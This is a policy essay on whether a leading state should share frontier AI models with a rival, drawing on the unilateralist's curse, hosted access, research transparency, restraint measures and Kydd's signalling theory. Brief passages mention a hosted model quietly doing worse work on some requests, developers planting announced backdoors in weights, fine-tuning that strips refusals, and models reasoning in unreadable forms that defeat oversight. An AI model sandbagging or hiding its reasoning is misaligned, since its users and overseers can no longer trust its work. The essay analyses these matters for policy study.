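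Suppose several governments hold a model, and each considers publishing it so that hospitals in poor countries can use it. Publication would do more harm than good, but each government has a 10% chance of concluding otherwise. The chance of a mistaken release is 10% with one holder and, by the same formula as before, 41% with five holders judging independently. This happens even though no government is reckless or malicious, because the decision falls to whichever one most underestimates the danger, and the other four cannot prevent the release by holding back. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

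Rendall and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to AI development, where even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe. A single developer that wrongly believes its system is under control and goes ahead with it could cause a catastrophe for all the others. The curse applies to acts that one holder can carry out alone, such as publishing weights or starting a dangerous training run.

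*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes that when any member of a group can act alone, each should be reluctant to do so. Holders of a shared model could apply this principle by agreeing that none of them will publish the model without the others' consent. Two online essays criticize the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the principle's proponents concede that history does not clearly support it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the problem shrinks when people know they are fallible, since they will then demand stronger evidence before acting alone.

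That reply works better for colleagues than for rival governments. A state that publishes a model to win friends abroad, or to undercut a competitor's companies, isn't trying to estimate what is best for everyone, so being humbler about its estimates wouldn't stop it from publishing.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to the decision to share. Several American companies have models near the frontier, and if each could decide for itself whether to give weights to China, the most optimistic would do so first. This is a reason to leave the choice to a government that has heard the objections, and to be suspicious of any company that is sure sharing is wise.

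### A lead as time to be careful

Amodei asks for a large lead so that democracies can use some of it to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same argument in 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to make AI safe.

A leader eight months ahead whose newest model sometimes ignores instructions can spend five months finding out why and still be three months ahead. If the rival already has the same model and is working on the next one, each month the leader spends investigating puts it a month behind.

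A joint laboratory would solve this problem only if the rival stopped working on its own. If the rival kept training in private on what it received, the leader would lose its margin and the race would continue. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether a rival that receives the technology would stop competing, and less about the value of time.

The lead could matter most when AI systems start doing most AI research themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leader would have a much larger margin to use for safety, but this would also give its rival far more to fear.

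But a lead improves safety only if the leading country uses it to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would care about making superintelligence safe. They argue that the Trump administration has instead announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether such a system would do what people intend. They say Aschenbrenner also assumed that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

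Trump's statements support their doubt. He has argued that regulation would help China, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he told other leaders at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. A government that thinks every delay helps its rival will keep its lead or try to extend it.

An American company also can't use the national lead for safety on its own, because if it pauses for five months, it may stay ahead of every Chinese developer but fall behind an American one. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The United States could use its lead for safety if its companies slowed down together, which would probably take a law or an agreement the government allowed.

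Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. They worry that officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more. A leader that published a similar limit, and promised to stop if tests showed a higher risk, could claim much more credibly that its lead protects everyone.

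A lead has some value even if nobody is using it to slow down today. An accident might persuade a government to slow down later, but it would no longer have that choice if it had given its lead away.

### What the leader cannot take back

Hendrycks and colleagues compare published weights to a recipe for a biological weapon, which remains usable as long as copies exist. Anyone with the weights can continue training the model: a little extra training can stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and training on virology papers can make it more useful for building a weapon. Nobody can monitor what its users ask. Later techniques may also make the model more capable than it was when tested, so a test before the transfer cannot establish how dangerous it will become.

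These warnings concern public release. Sharing weights with a government that guarded them well would be less dangerous, but the leader cannot ensure that they stay well guarded forever. A later government might be less careful, or a thief might succeed years after the transfer. Hosted access would avoid this problem.

A leading state that is unsure whether sharing would help has a reason to wait, because it can share a model later but can't take it back once shared. This reasoning is sound when nothing terrible can happen in the meantime. But a rival might attack a data centre or rush an unsafe system into use, and nobody could undo that either. The offer also loses value with time, because a rival that has caught up on its own won't be reassured by being given what it already has.

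The leader may also give up less by sharing than it thinks, because if it can't keep a superpower from stealing its weights, refusing to share may not keep them from China for long. Theft is uncertain, however, and a thief can't be sure what it has taken. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief would be afraid to use them. A government given the weights would have the same worry and might not use them for anything important.

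### What American officials and companies say

American officials mostly speak of AI as a contest to win. Trump has repeatedly declared that whichever nation leads in AI wins, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also tightened some controls, issuing rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

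The same officials are willing to share some things. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two governments should have no illusions about their differences, but he wanted the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

OpenAI and Anthropic say protecting the American lead is a matter of national security, but both also call for cooperation with China on safety. Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions but writes that slowing AI down worldwide will require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded to his essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Nvidia, which sells the chips, has generally favoured exporting some of them to China.

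David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, argued on Fox News in September against an agreement to slow AI down. During the Cold War, he argued, the United States could check whether the Soviet Union kept its nuclear promises, but nobody could check whether China kept its promises about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. The same objection applies to promises that a state might make in return for shared models.

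Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who want more cooperation than Sacks does, accept much of the premise. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, they explain that nuclear weapons need special facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas the same AI may serve a bank and an army. Checking how a state uses it would mean looking into that state's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that distinguish military from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware.

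Some promises are easier to check than others. If China promised not to publish a shared model and then did so, everyone would soon know, though by then it would be too late to recall the weights. A promise not to build new large data centres would also be fairly easy to check, because they are hard to hide. But a ministry could remove the safeguards from its own copy on an ordinary set of computers, and satellite images would not reveal it.

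Sharing also leaves the leader with most of the verification problem. The laggard can test the model it receives, though it can't be sure the leader hasn't kept a better one. The leader gets only promises about what the laggard will do with the model, and it must hand over the weights before it can find out whether the laggard keeps them.

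## The case for partial sharing and other reassurance

Several researchers have looked for ways to reassure a rival without sharing model weights. The leader could share AI safety methods, let the rival use its models remotely, let others see its research, or limit what its own government can do with AI. None of these would let the rival run the leader's models as it likes, but some would reassure it much more than others.

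### Sharing safety methods

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so Washington gained from making Soviet weapons safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

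The example comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared American nuclear safety assistance to the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. Soviet engineers who understood the idea behind an early nuclear weapon lock could build their own. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead, so explaining how to fit one means discussing how the warhead works, and the recipient needs practical skills that are hard to learn from documents. American and Russian weapons scientists could exchange such knowledge in the 1990s because their laboratories worked together for years. In the same decade, the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with locks, fearing that it would reveal too much about American warheads. After 2001, it gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials worried that an American device might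 contain a hidden off switch.

Safety methods for AI vary in the same way. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident without discussing how either builds its models, but a method for monitoring one particular model may make sense only to people who know its design. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests that risk management and incident reporting are safer subjects for cooperation than technical work. It adds that cooperation in a crisis may depend on experts who already know each other. Such ties are fragile, as the two countries' work on nuclear security shows. They opened a joint centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official work, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that helps keep talks going between experts.

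Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of AI safety research. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
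| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | States bend the standards to suit their own interests | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a shared computing cluster | Partners use it to build stronger models, or tamper with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Tests of dangerous skills reveal secrets or show a rival how to get more out of its own models | More challenging |

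Sharing evaluations can help a rival improve its models, because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to create that skill a way to measure progress. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation in the two harder areas. Sharing software for running tests, or tests for false and biased answers, would reveal little sensitive information.

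Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so an area they rate as low-risk may also do little to reassure a rival. Protocols are low-risk partly because they record what both sides already know. Verification offers more reassurance, because jointly developed methods would weaken Sacks's objection that nobody could verify China's promises. The methods are still immature, and each side might suspect the other of planting a flaw in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

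Better safety methods may also speed up deployment. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it to make models behave well, but it also makes them more useful. Suppose a ministry runs 100 AI agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, so it should expect one accident a year. If a shared method halves that chance and the ministry still runs 100 agents, it should expect one accident every two years. But if it now trusts the agents enough to run 300, it should expect 1.5 a year. The method lowers the expected number of accidents only if the ministry runs fewer than 200 agents.

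The strength of this objection depends on what limits deployment now. If a state holds its agents back because they are unreliable, it would use more of them once safety methods made them more reliable. But a state that fears falling behind may deploy them whatever the risk, in which case better methods would prevent accidents without adding many agents. The case for sharing safety methods is therefore strongest in the kind of reckless race that advocates of sharing fear. Even there, the methods would do little about deliberate misuse or a rival's fear of domination.

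### Hosted access instead of weights

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, describes how hosted access could work. Finished models would run in data centres that accept any request but release only verified model outputs, so that nobody could smuggle the weights out. The operators would keep records of dangerous uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Users could have complete privacy only with models behind the frontier.

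Hosted access doesn't add another holder of the model, and the leader can withdraw the model everywhere at once if it discovers a dangerous flaw. The rival could still misuse answers that the monitoring fails to catch, or train its own model on them.

Access would give the rival information as well as a commercial service. The AI Futures Project believes that using a model reveals much more about it than reading test results or a description. A Chinese official who could try the best American models would have less need to rely on rumours about them. The experience could calm or alarm the official, though, and it would not show whether a stronger model was running in private.

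Hosted access does least to calm a rival's fear of what the leader might do in a crisis. The AI Futures Project explains that ordinary users have little power over a model somebody else runs. The model may refuse some requests, or perhaps quietly do worse work on them. Its maker may have trained it to favour certain interests, and a government can order the maker to do so. In a crisis, "the hard power is with the company and/or government". A foreign ministry would be more exposed than an ordinary user, because the government giving the orders might be its enemy.

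Hosted access to American models could ease a rival's fear of missing out on new medicines and economic growth. It does much less to ease the fear of military defeat, which is the one that could lead to a preventive attack. If Chinese hospitals, banks and ministries came to depend on American models and a dispute over Taiwan then turned into a blockade, Washington could disrupt all of those institutions within hours. Beijing would foresee this, so it would keep building its own models and might see the offer of access as an attempt to gain leverage.

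The leader could make access harder to cut off by promising a long notice period, or by placing the servers in a third country whose government would keep them running during a dispute. But a government that controlled the servers would also have a better chance of stealing the weights. The harder access is to revoke, the closer the danger comes to that of handing the model over. A more modest offer might be private use of a year-old model. The rival could use it without revealing its questions, and the leader would risk less from misuse.

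### Opening research to each other's view

Hosted access leaves the rival guessing about what the leader is working on. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal that would end most of that guessing. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Rodriguez and Cox that the first principle was to buy time and the second was "total research transparency".

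Under this principle, American and Chinese developers would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. They would still protect the weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information. Plan A would therefore give a rival the knowledge to make the models but not the finished models.

Developers would train new models in special data centres watched by American and Chinese monitors. Anyone could ask for information from inside, but no more than about one megabyte per second could leave, and everything that left would be public. The limit would make it hard to smuggle out model weights, which are very large files. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about twelve days if a thief could use the whole connection, and more than three years if the thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic.

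The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four levels of openness and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. Its figures are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts.

| Arrangement | Who could see the research | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public, almost immediately | About 67% |
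| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries on site, with edited reports for everyone else | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside | About 14% |
| A ban on AI research that uses large amounts of computing power | Nobody, because there would be no such research | Not applicable |

Even the most open arrangement would not reveal all progress, because some of it consists of large datasets, which are harder to pass on than a clever design. Filtered transparency would leak almost half, mainly because researchers would go home remembering what they had learned. By these estimates, shutting the public out would keep only another fifth secret.

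The AI Futures Project prefers full openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. At present, a regulator who wants to know whether a new training method is safe must ask people who work for the company that invented it. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes, and many more people could check whether a company or country was breaking the agreement.

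Openness would also weaken the reason to race. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people look for signs of dangerous plans. A company might make its model more capable by letting it reason in a form nobody can read, and the advantage might be worth the loss of oversight if the company could keep the method secret. But if competitors could see the method immediately, the company would lose oversight and gain almost nothing over them.

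Mutual openness could reassure a rival more than any other measure that doesn't involve sharing model weights, because it gives the rival both knowledge of the leader's plans and some benefit from its technology. The other measures give it only one of these. Beijing would see what American developers were doing and could use their discoveries to catch up. Washington would see Chinese research in return, which would ease its own worry about cheating.

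But anyone could use the algorithms the developers published, including a government running a secret project and contributing nothing. The greatest danger would come from a method that made powerful AI possible with few chips, since a small group could then use it without the kind of data centre that inspectors look for. The AI Futures Project's main answer is to stop developers from discovering too many new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. Its plan therefore depends on an agreement to slow research, and if that agreement collapsed, nobody could take back what the developers had published.

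The plan would also be hard to get anyone to accept. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose it. It also worries that companies would avoid safety research that might make them look bad publicly. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls the idea "a very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited arrangement in which outside auditors inspect the developers. Auditors could reassure a rival that a company was keeping to agreed limits while revealing much less about how to catch up.

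### Showing restraint without sharing

A leader could also keep its technology and research to itself and try to convince others that it will not use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might do this, starting with steps it could take soon and ending with some that depend on technology nobody has built.

Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A model that followed such a rule would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. They see this mainly as a signal, since current training methods sometimes fail and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training. The rule would be much more reassuring if no American model would ever break it, even on the government's orders. But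 a rival would have to check every known model and make sure there were no secret ones. A model that refused to design weapons might still help with scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons. And if developers made the rule impossible to remove, they might be unable to correct the model when it misbehaved in other ways.

Other steps would make it harder for a president to launch a surprise attack. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to end them within 60 days unless Congress approves. Administrations have avoided this limit by arguing that an operation did not count as hostilities, as in Libya in 2011. The Trump administration said it did not need approval for its strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult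 Congress before using force against another state. They warn that the wording would matter. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, while an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Congress would also need to tighten the rules on covert action, which sometimes let a president notify only eight of its members.

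Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty, and giving Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI. Neither would require giving up much, but a new rule about secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest's more ambitious ideas would penalize breaking the promise. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the United States attacked. They see several problems with this. If the assets came back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack. A sum large enough to matter today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. And a country strong enough to overpower its rival might also seize the assets back.

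One proposal is to use computer chips as collateral, which might work better than money. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host country could destroy the chips, so to protect them the United States would have to strike both countries at once. Like a hosted-access customer, it would depend on equipment that somebody else could switch off. A rival might believe the commitment because the sacrifice would be serious, but Washington would probably refuse for the same reason.

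Two further ideas would build restraint into military equipment. One is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up a large part of the arsenal and neither side could fool the sensors that detect an attack. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a certain border would be easier to design, because it only has to detect its own location. The other idea is a mechanism that disables important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if the United States strikes first. A false alarm could badly weaken the country, and an emergency override would let an aggressor avoid the penalty.

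Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such drastic measures today. Even a combination of measures might not reassure a rival that was sure Washington would gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that AI can give any state such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 6%. If they would consider a preventive attack only when the risk was above 5%, American measures that lowered the last probability to 30% would be enough, since the combined risk would fall to 4.5%. But if they were certain of the first two points, the risk would start at 40%, and the same measures would only lower it to 30%.

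Restraint therefore works best when the rival's fear is moderate, and it does not spread dangerous technology to new holders. But the leader gives up some military freedom and may weaken its defences. Restraint also leaves the rival without the benefits of better AI, so a rival that wants those benefits for their own sake would keep racing.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so his plan relies mainly on making an attack pointless. Each country would strengthen its computer security, protect its data centres, and spread them out so that no single attack could cripple them. A government confident that its AI industry would survive an attack would have less need to judge its rival's intentions.

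Mazarr also suggests hiding parts of the AI industry, which would conflict with mutual openness. Plan A requires each government to see how the other uses its computing power, and an inspector's map of data centres would also serve as a list of targets. Stronger buildings and spare capacity would avoid this conflict because they offer protection even when the other side knows where the sites are.

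He is confident in this approach because he thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one country gains total power. If he is right, rivals have less to fear, and modest measures may be enough. But if progress is sudden, each side would have to trust the other's promises just when breaking them would bring the greatest reward.

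## Whether sharing would make a rival feel safer

Sharing frontier AI can prevent a reckless race or a preventive attack only if it makes the rival feel safer. The rival may not feel safer, even though the leader would be giving up something valuable, because it knows that a leader planning to dominate it would also want it to relax.

### When a gesture persuades

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard theory of how one state can reassure another. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A gesture has a price, and being believed has a value. The gesture persuades when both of these are true:

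- For a trustworthy state, value of being believed ≥ price of the gesture.
- For an untrustworthy state, value of being believed < price of the gesture.

If the first condition fails, nobody makes the gesture. If the second fails, untrustworthy states make it too, and the other side learns nothing from it. Both kinds of state risk being cheated when they cooperate, but an untrustworthy state can lose more because it also gives up a chance to cheat.

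Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's theory into a game played for money. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing which kind of player the other is. They see the result and then play a second round. The payoffs in the second round are:

| What happens | Trustworthy player gets | Untrustworthy player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
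| Only the other player cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Only this player cooperates | $0 | $0 |

The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a number that sets its stakes. Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy, and expects trustworthy players to cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones to defect. At equal stakes, a trustworthy player who cooperates expects $0.33 in the first round and $0.56 in the second, for a total of $0.89. Defecting would bring only $0.78, because the other player would then consider the defector an enemy. An untrustworthy player expects $0.89 from defecting and $0.78 from pretending to be trustworthy. Only trustworthy players therefore cooperate in the first round, so cooperating convinces the other player that they are trustworthy.

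The same calculation gives different results at other stakes:

| First-round stakes, as a multiple of the second | Trustworthy: cooperate or defect | Untrustworthy: cooperate or defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.62 or $0.42 | $0.60 or $0.44 | Untrustworthy players copy the gesture |
| 1 | $0.89 or $0.78 | $0.78 or $0.89 | The gesture persuades |
| 2.5 | $1.39 or $1.44 | $1.11 or $1.72 | Trustworthy players won't take the risk |

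With these payoffs, the first round must be worth between two-thirds and two times as much as the second. If each player thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the other is trustworthy, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much. The range never disappears, which is why Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that trustworthy states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

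Governments that deeply distrust each other should therefore start by sharing something modest, such as safety methods or an older model, and move to larger exchanges if that goes well. But they would have to get the size of the first step almost exactly right. If it is too small, even a hostile state would be willing to take that step.

### Testing the theory with players

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play this game at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. Each session ran for 24 to 43 games, with partners assigned at random for each game. The chance that a partner was trustworthy was one in three, one in two or two in three, and everyone knew which. The first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. After the first round, players guessed whether their partner was trustworthy and earned 50 cents if they were right.

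The gesture worked as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was only a weak sign of trustworthiness. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle.

But the gesture worked much less often than predicted. Yoder and Haynes chose the conditions to favour cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the theory predicted that trustworthy pairs would always cooperate. Averaged over all levels of trust, second-round cooperation between trustworthy players peaked at just over 40%. Even when two in three partners were trustworthy, it peaked at 54%. When only one in three was trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of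 the time, even at middling stakes.

Excessive suspicion seems to explain part of the shortfall. When cooperating made sense for a trustworthy player, players defected 43% of the time. In one high-trust version of the game, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting. The players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation and guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, versus 79% for those who cooperated.

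Foreign ministries may do better than the students because they have specialists who judge other governments, as well as spies and years of contact. On the other hand, the students did not risk a country's independence by trusting the wrong person. The experiment suggests that a well-chosen gesture would help, but that it would often fail even between two governments that both meant well.

### Why a hostile leader would pay too

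In the game, the second round is worth at most a few times as much as the first. A leader that expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would have far more to gain later than anything it could give up now. By Kydd's reasoning, almost any gesture it made now would then be too small to reveal its intentions.

Patell and Guest, who propose forms of restraint meant to calm a rival without sharing, make this argument formally. In their model, the leader first gives something up to show goodwill. The rival then decides whether to attack. If it does not, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. A leader with no wish to dominate will give up at most what it would lose in the war it hopes to avoid. A hostile leader will give up as much as that amount plus what it would gain from domination. If the leader would lose 10 in a war and a hostile leader would gain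 50 from domination, the peaceful leader will give up at most 10 and the hostile leader up to 60. The hostile leader would therefore accept any sacrifice that the peaceful leader would.

This result applies to any cost that the leader pays regardless of what it does later, such as a fixed yearly payment or the sales lost by giving the rival one model. A rival that understood the argument would accept the model but still worry.

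A penalty that the leader suffers only if it attacks is more promising. If the penalty is larger than the gain from domination, even a hostile leader will hold back, so the rival no longer needs to know the leader's intentions. Finding a large enough penalty is difficult. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and a state that could overpower everyone would have less to fear from foreign disapproval.

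Patell and Guest find one case in which accepting such a penalty would also reveal a leader's intentions. A hostile leader might fear being overtaken so much that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use. It would refuse the penalty, so a leader that accepted it would prove that it was not of this kind. But a rival would be unwise to count on facing an aggressor that fearful.

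Yoder and Haynes are more hopeful, citing newer models, some of them their own, in which trustworthy states can in theory reassure each other even as one grows stronger. The disagreement is about how complete the leader's superiority would be. Patell and Guest assume that a state with a decisive advantage could attack at almost no risk. If superior AI left the rival's nuclear forces intact, as Fearon expects, aggression would still be costly and a hostile leader would have less to gain by waiting. Sharing AI would then be better evidence of good intentions. A rival with the most extreme fears would therefore be the hardest to reassure by sharing.

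### Intentions that change with power

A rival might also believe that today's leader is peaceful and still expect trouble. Governments change, and a president who never considered dominating China might do so once it became easy. Patell and Guest show that the rival will hold off from attacking only if

chance that the leader turns hostile ≤ cost of war to the rival ÷ loss from being dominated.

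Suppose the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if it were dominated. It will then tolerate up to a 20% chance that a peaceful leader turns hostile. If the chance is 10% a year, the total risk is 19% after two years and 27% after three. The rival would have reason to attack if it expected to be exposed for three years, but not two. If it were only 90% sure that the leader was peaceful today, the total risk would already be 27% after two years.

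Barack Obama's government negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and Donald Trump withdrew from it three years later. A Chinese government considering an American promise about AI has to consider that the next president may abandon it, and may command much stronger AI.

But the rival needs reassurance only until it can protect itself. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect to catch up or find some other source of strength. In the example, sharing that shortened the wait from three years to two would bring the risk back below the rival's limit, even if the rival learned nothing about the leader's character.

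### What would make sharing reassuring

Sharing therefore reassures the rival mainly by removing the lead. If the rival had equally good AI, a hostile leader could do it less harm. Suppose this cut the rival's loss from 100 to 25, while it would still lose 20 in a war. It would then have reason to attack only if it thought the leader was more than 80% likely to turn hostile. If the loss fell below 20, it would have no reason to attack even if it were certain the leader would turn hostile.

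Sharing could calm a rival that thinks so badly of the leader, as few other measures could, but the leader would have to share repeatedly because it would go on training better models. Suppose the rival believes that a four-month lead could be decisive. If the leader handed over its best model every six months, the rival would feel unsafe for the last two months of each cycle. Handing one over every three months would avoid this, but the leader could not then spend five months testing a model before sharing it. Longer testing might make each transfer safer, but the rival would have to wait longer for it.

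Regular transfers would also give the rival early warning. If the leader's intentions changed and it stopped sharing, the rival would notice a missed delivery while the gap between them was still small. A promise to use AI peacefully gives no such warning before the leader breaks it.

The warning works only if the rival can tell it is getting the best model, but the leader could keep a better one secret. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

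The rival also needs enough computing power to use what it receives, so Goldstein and Salib would divide computing power between the two countries. If AI does much of the research, a country that can run five times as many copies of the same model will soon have the better model again. Beijing might therefore see an offer of model weights as a largely empty concession if China's supply of chips were still restricted.

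Chips raise the same question of control as hosted access. If the leader sold chips to the rival that it could shut down remotely, the rival would own the model but still need the leader's permission to run it. The most reassuring transfer would combine current weights with chips the leader could not disable, but American officials would also find that transfer the hardest to accept.

Having equally capable AI might not make either side feel safe. If AI gave a large advantage to whichever country struck first, two countries with the same model could fear each other more than when one was clearly ahead. The country that shared its model would also worry that it had strengthened a state it did not trust. A rival that foresaw this worry might expect the sharing to stop.

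### How people interpret conciliation

The discussion so far assumes that the rival reasons carefully about what it sees. Experiments on public opinion suggest that many people instead interpret a gesture to fit what they already believe. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most in response to costly signals, and the signals pushed opinions further apart.

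If officials behave the same way, sharing a model with China would mostly persuade Chinese officials who were already relaxed about the United States. Those who wanted to attack or race would probably suspect a trick. The effect on policy would depend on which group had more influence, and the United States would have trouble finding that out because China's political system is closed.

Other experiments suggest a bias against friendly gestures. According to *Quick on the Draw*, Americans see it as a credible sign of aggression when another country mobilises a small part of its army, but do not see it as conciliatory when a country withdraws even a large part. Sharing AI might therefore calm a rival less than a small hostile act would alarm it. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Chinese observer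 with the same bias would give more weight to those rules than to anything the presidents said about guardrails.

In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. The experiment concerned willingness to fight, not peaceful intentions, but governments also judge intentions in groups. The result suggests that a gesture made before a committee has settled on its view would do more good than a larger one made later.

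Some evidence is more encouraging. Patell and Guest report that Takei (2025) concluded from a survey experiment on reputation and assurances in East Asia that what a state stands to lose by breaking its word can make its assurances credible. They also cite research in which a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more believable. A country could build such a reputation through years of ordinary conduct, without sharing anything dangerous. But a reputation earned while a state was constrained may count for less once the state is powerful enough to ignore what others think.

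These studies test ordinary people, many of them American, in situations quite unlike a transfer of frontier AI. They are better evidence of how suspicion works than of how strong it would be among China's leaders.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders worried that a country with such a shield could launch a nuclear attack and then block the weakened response. Reagan responded that the United States would share the shield with them.

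Reagan told Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985 that whichever country developed a workable defence would share it, so that neither could use it to prepare a first strike. He also offered to open American laboratories so that Soviet scientists could see that nobody there was building an offensive weapon, and said the two sides would decide together whether to deploy anything. This account comes from the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), which paraphrases what each man said.

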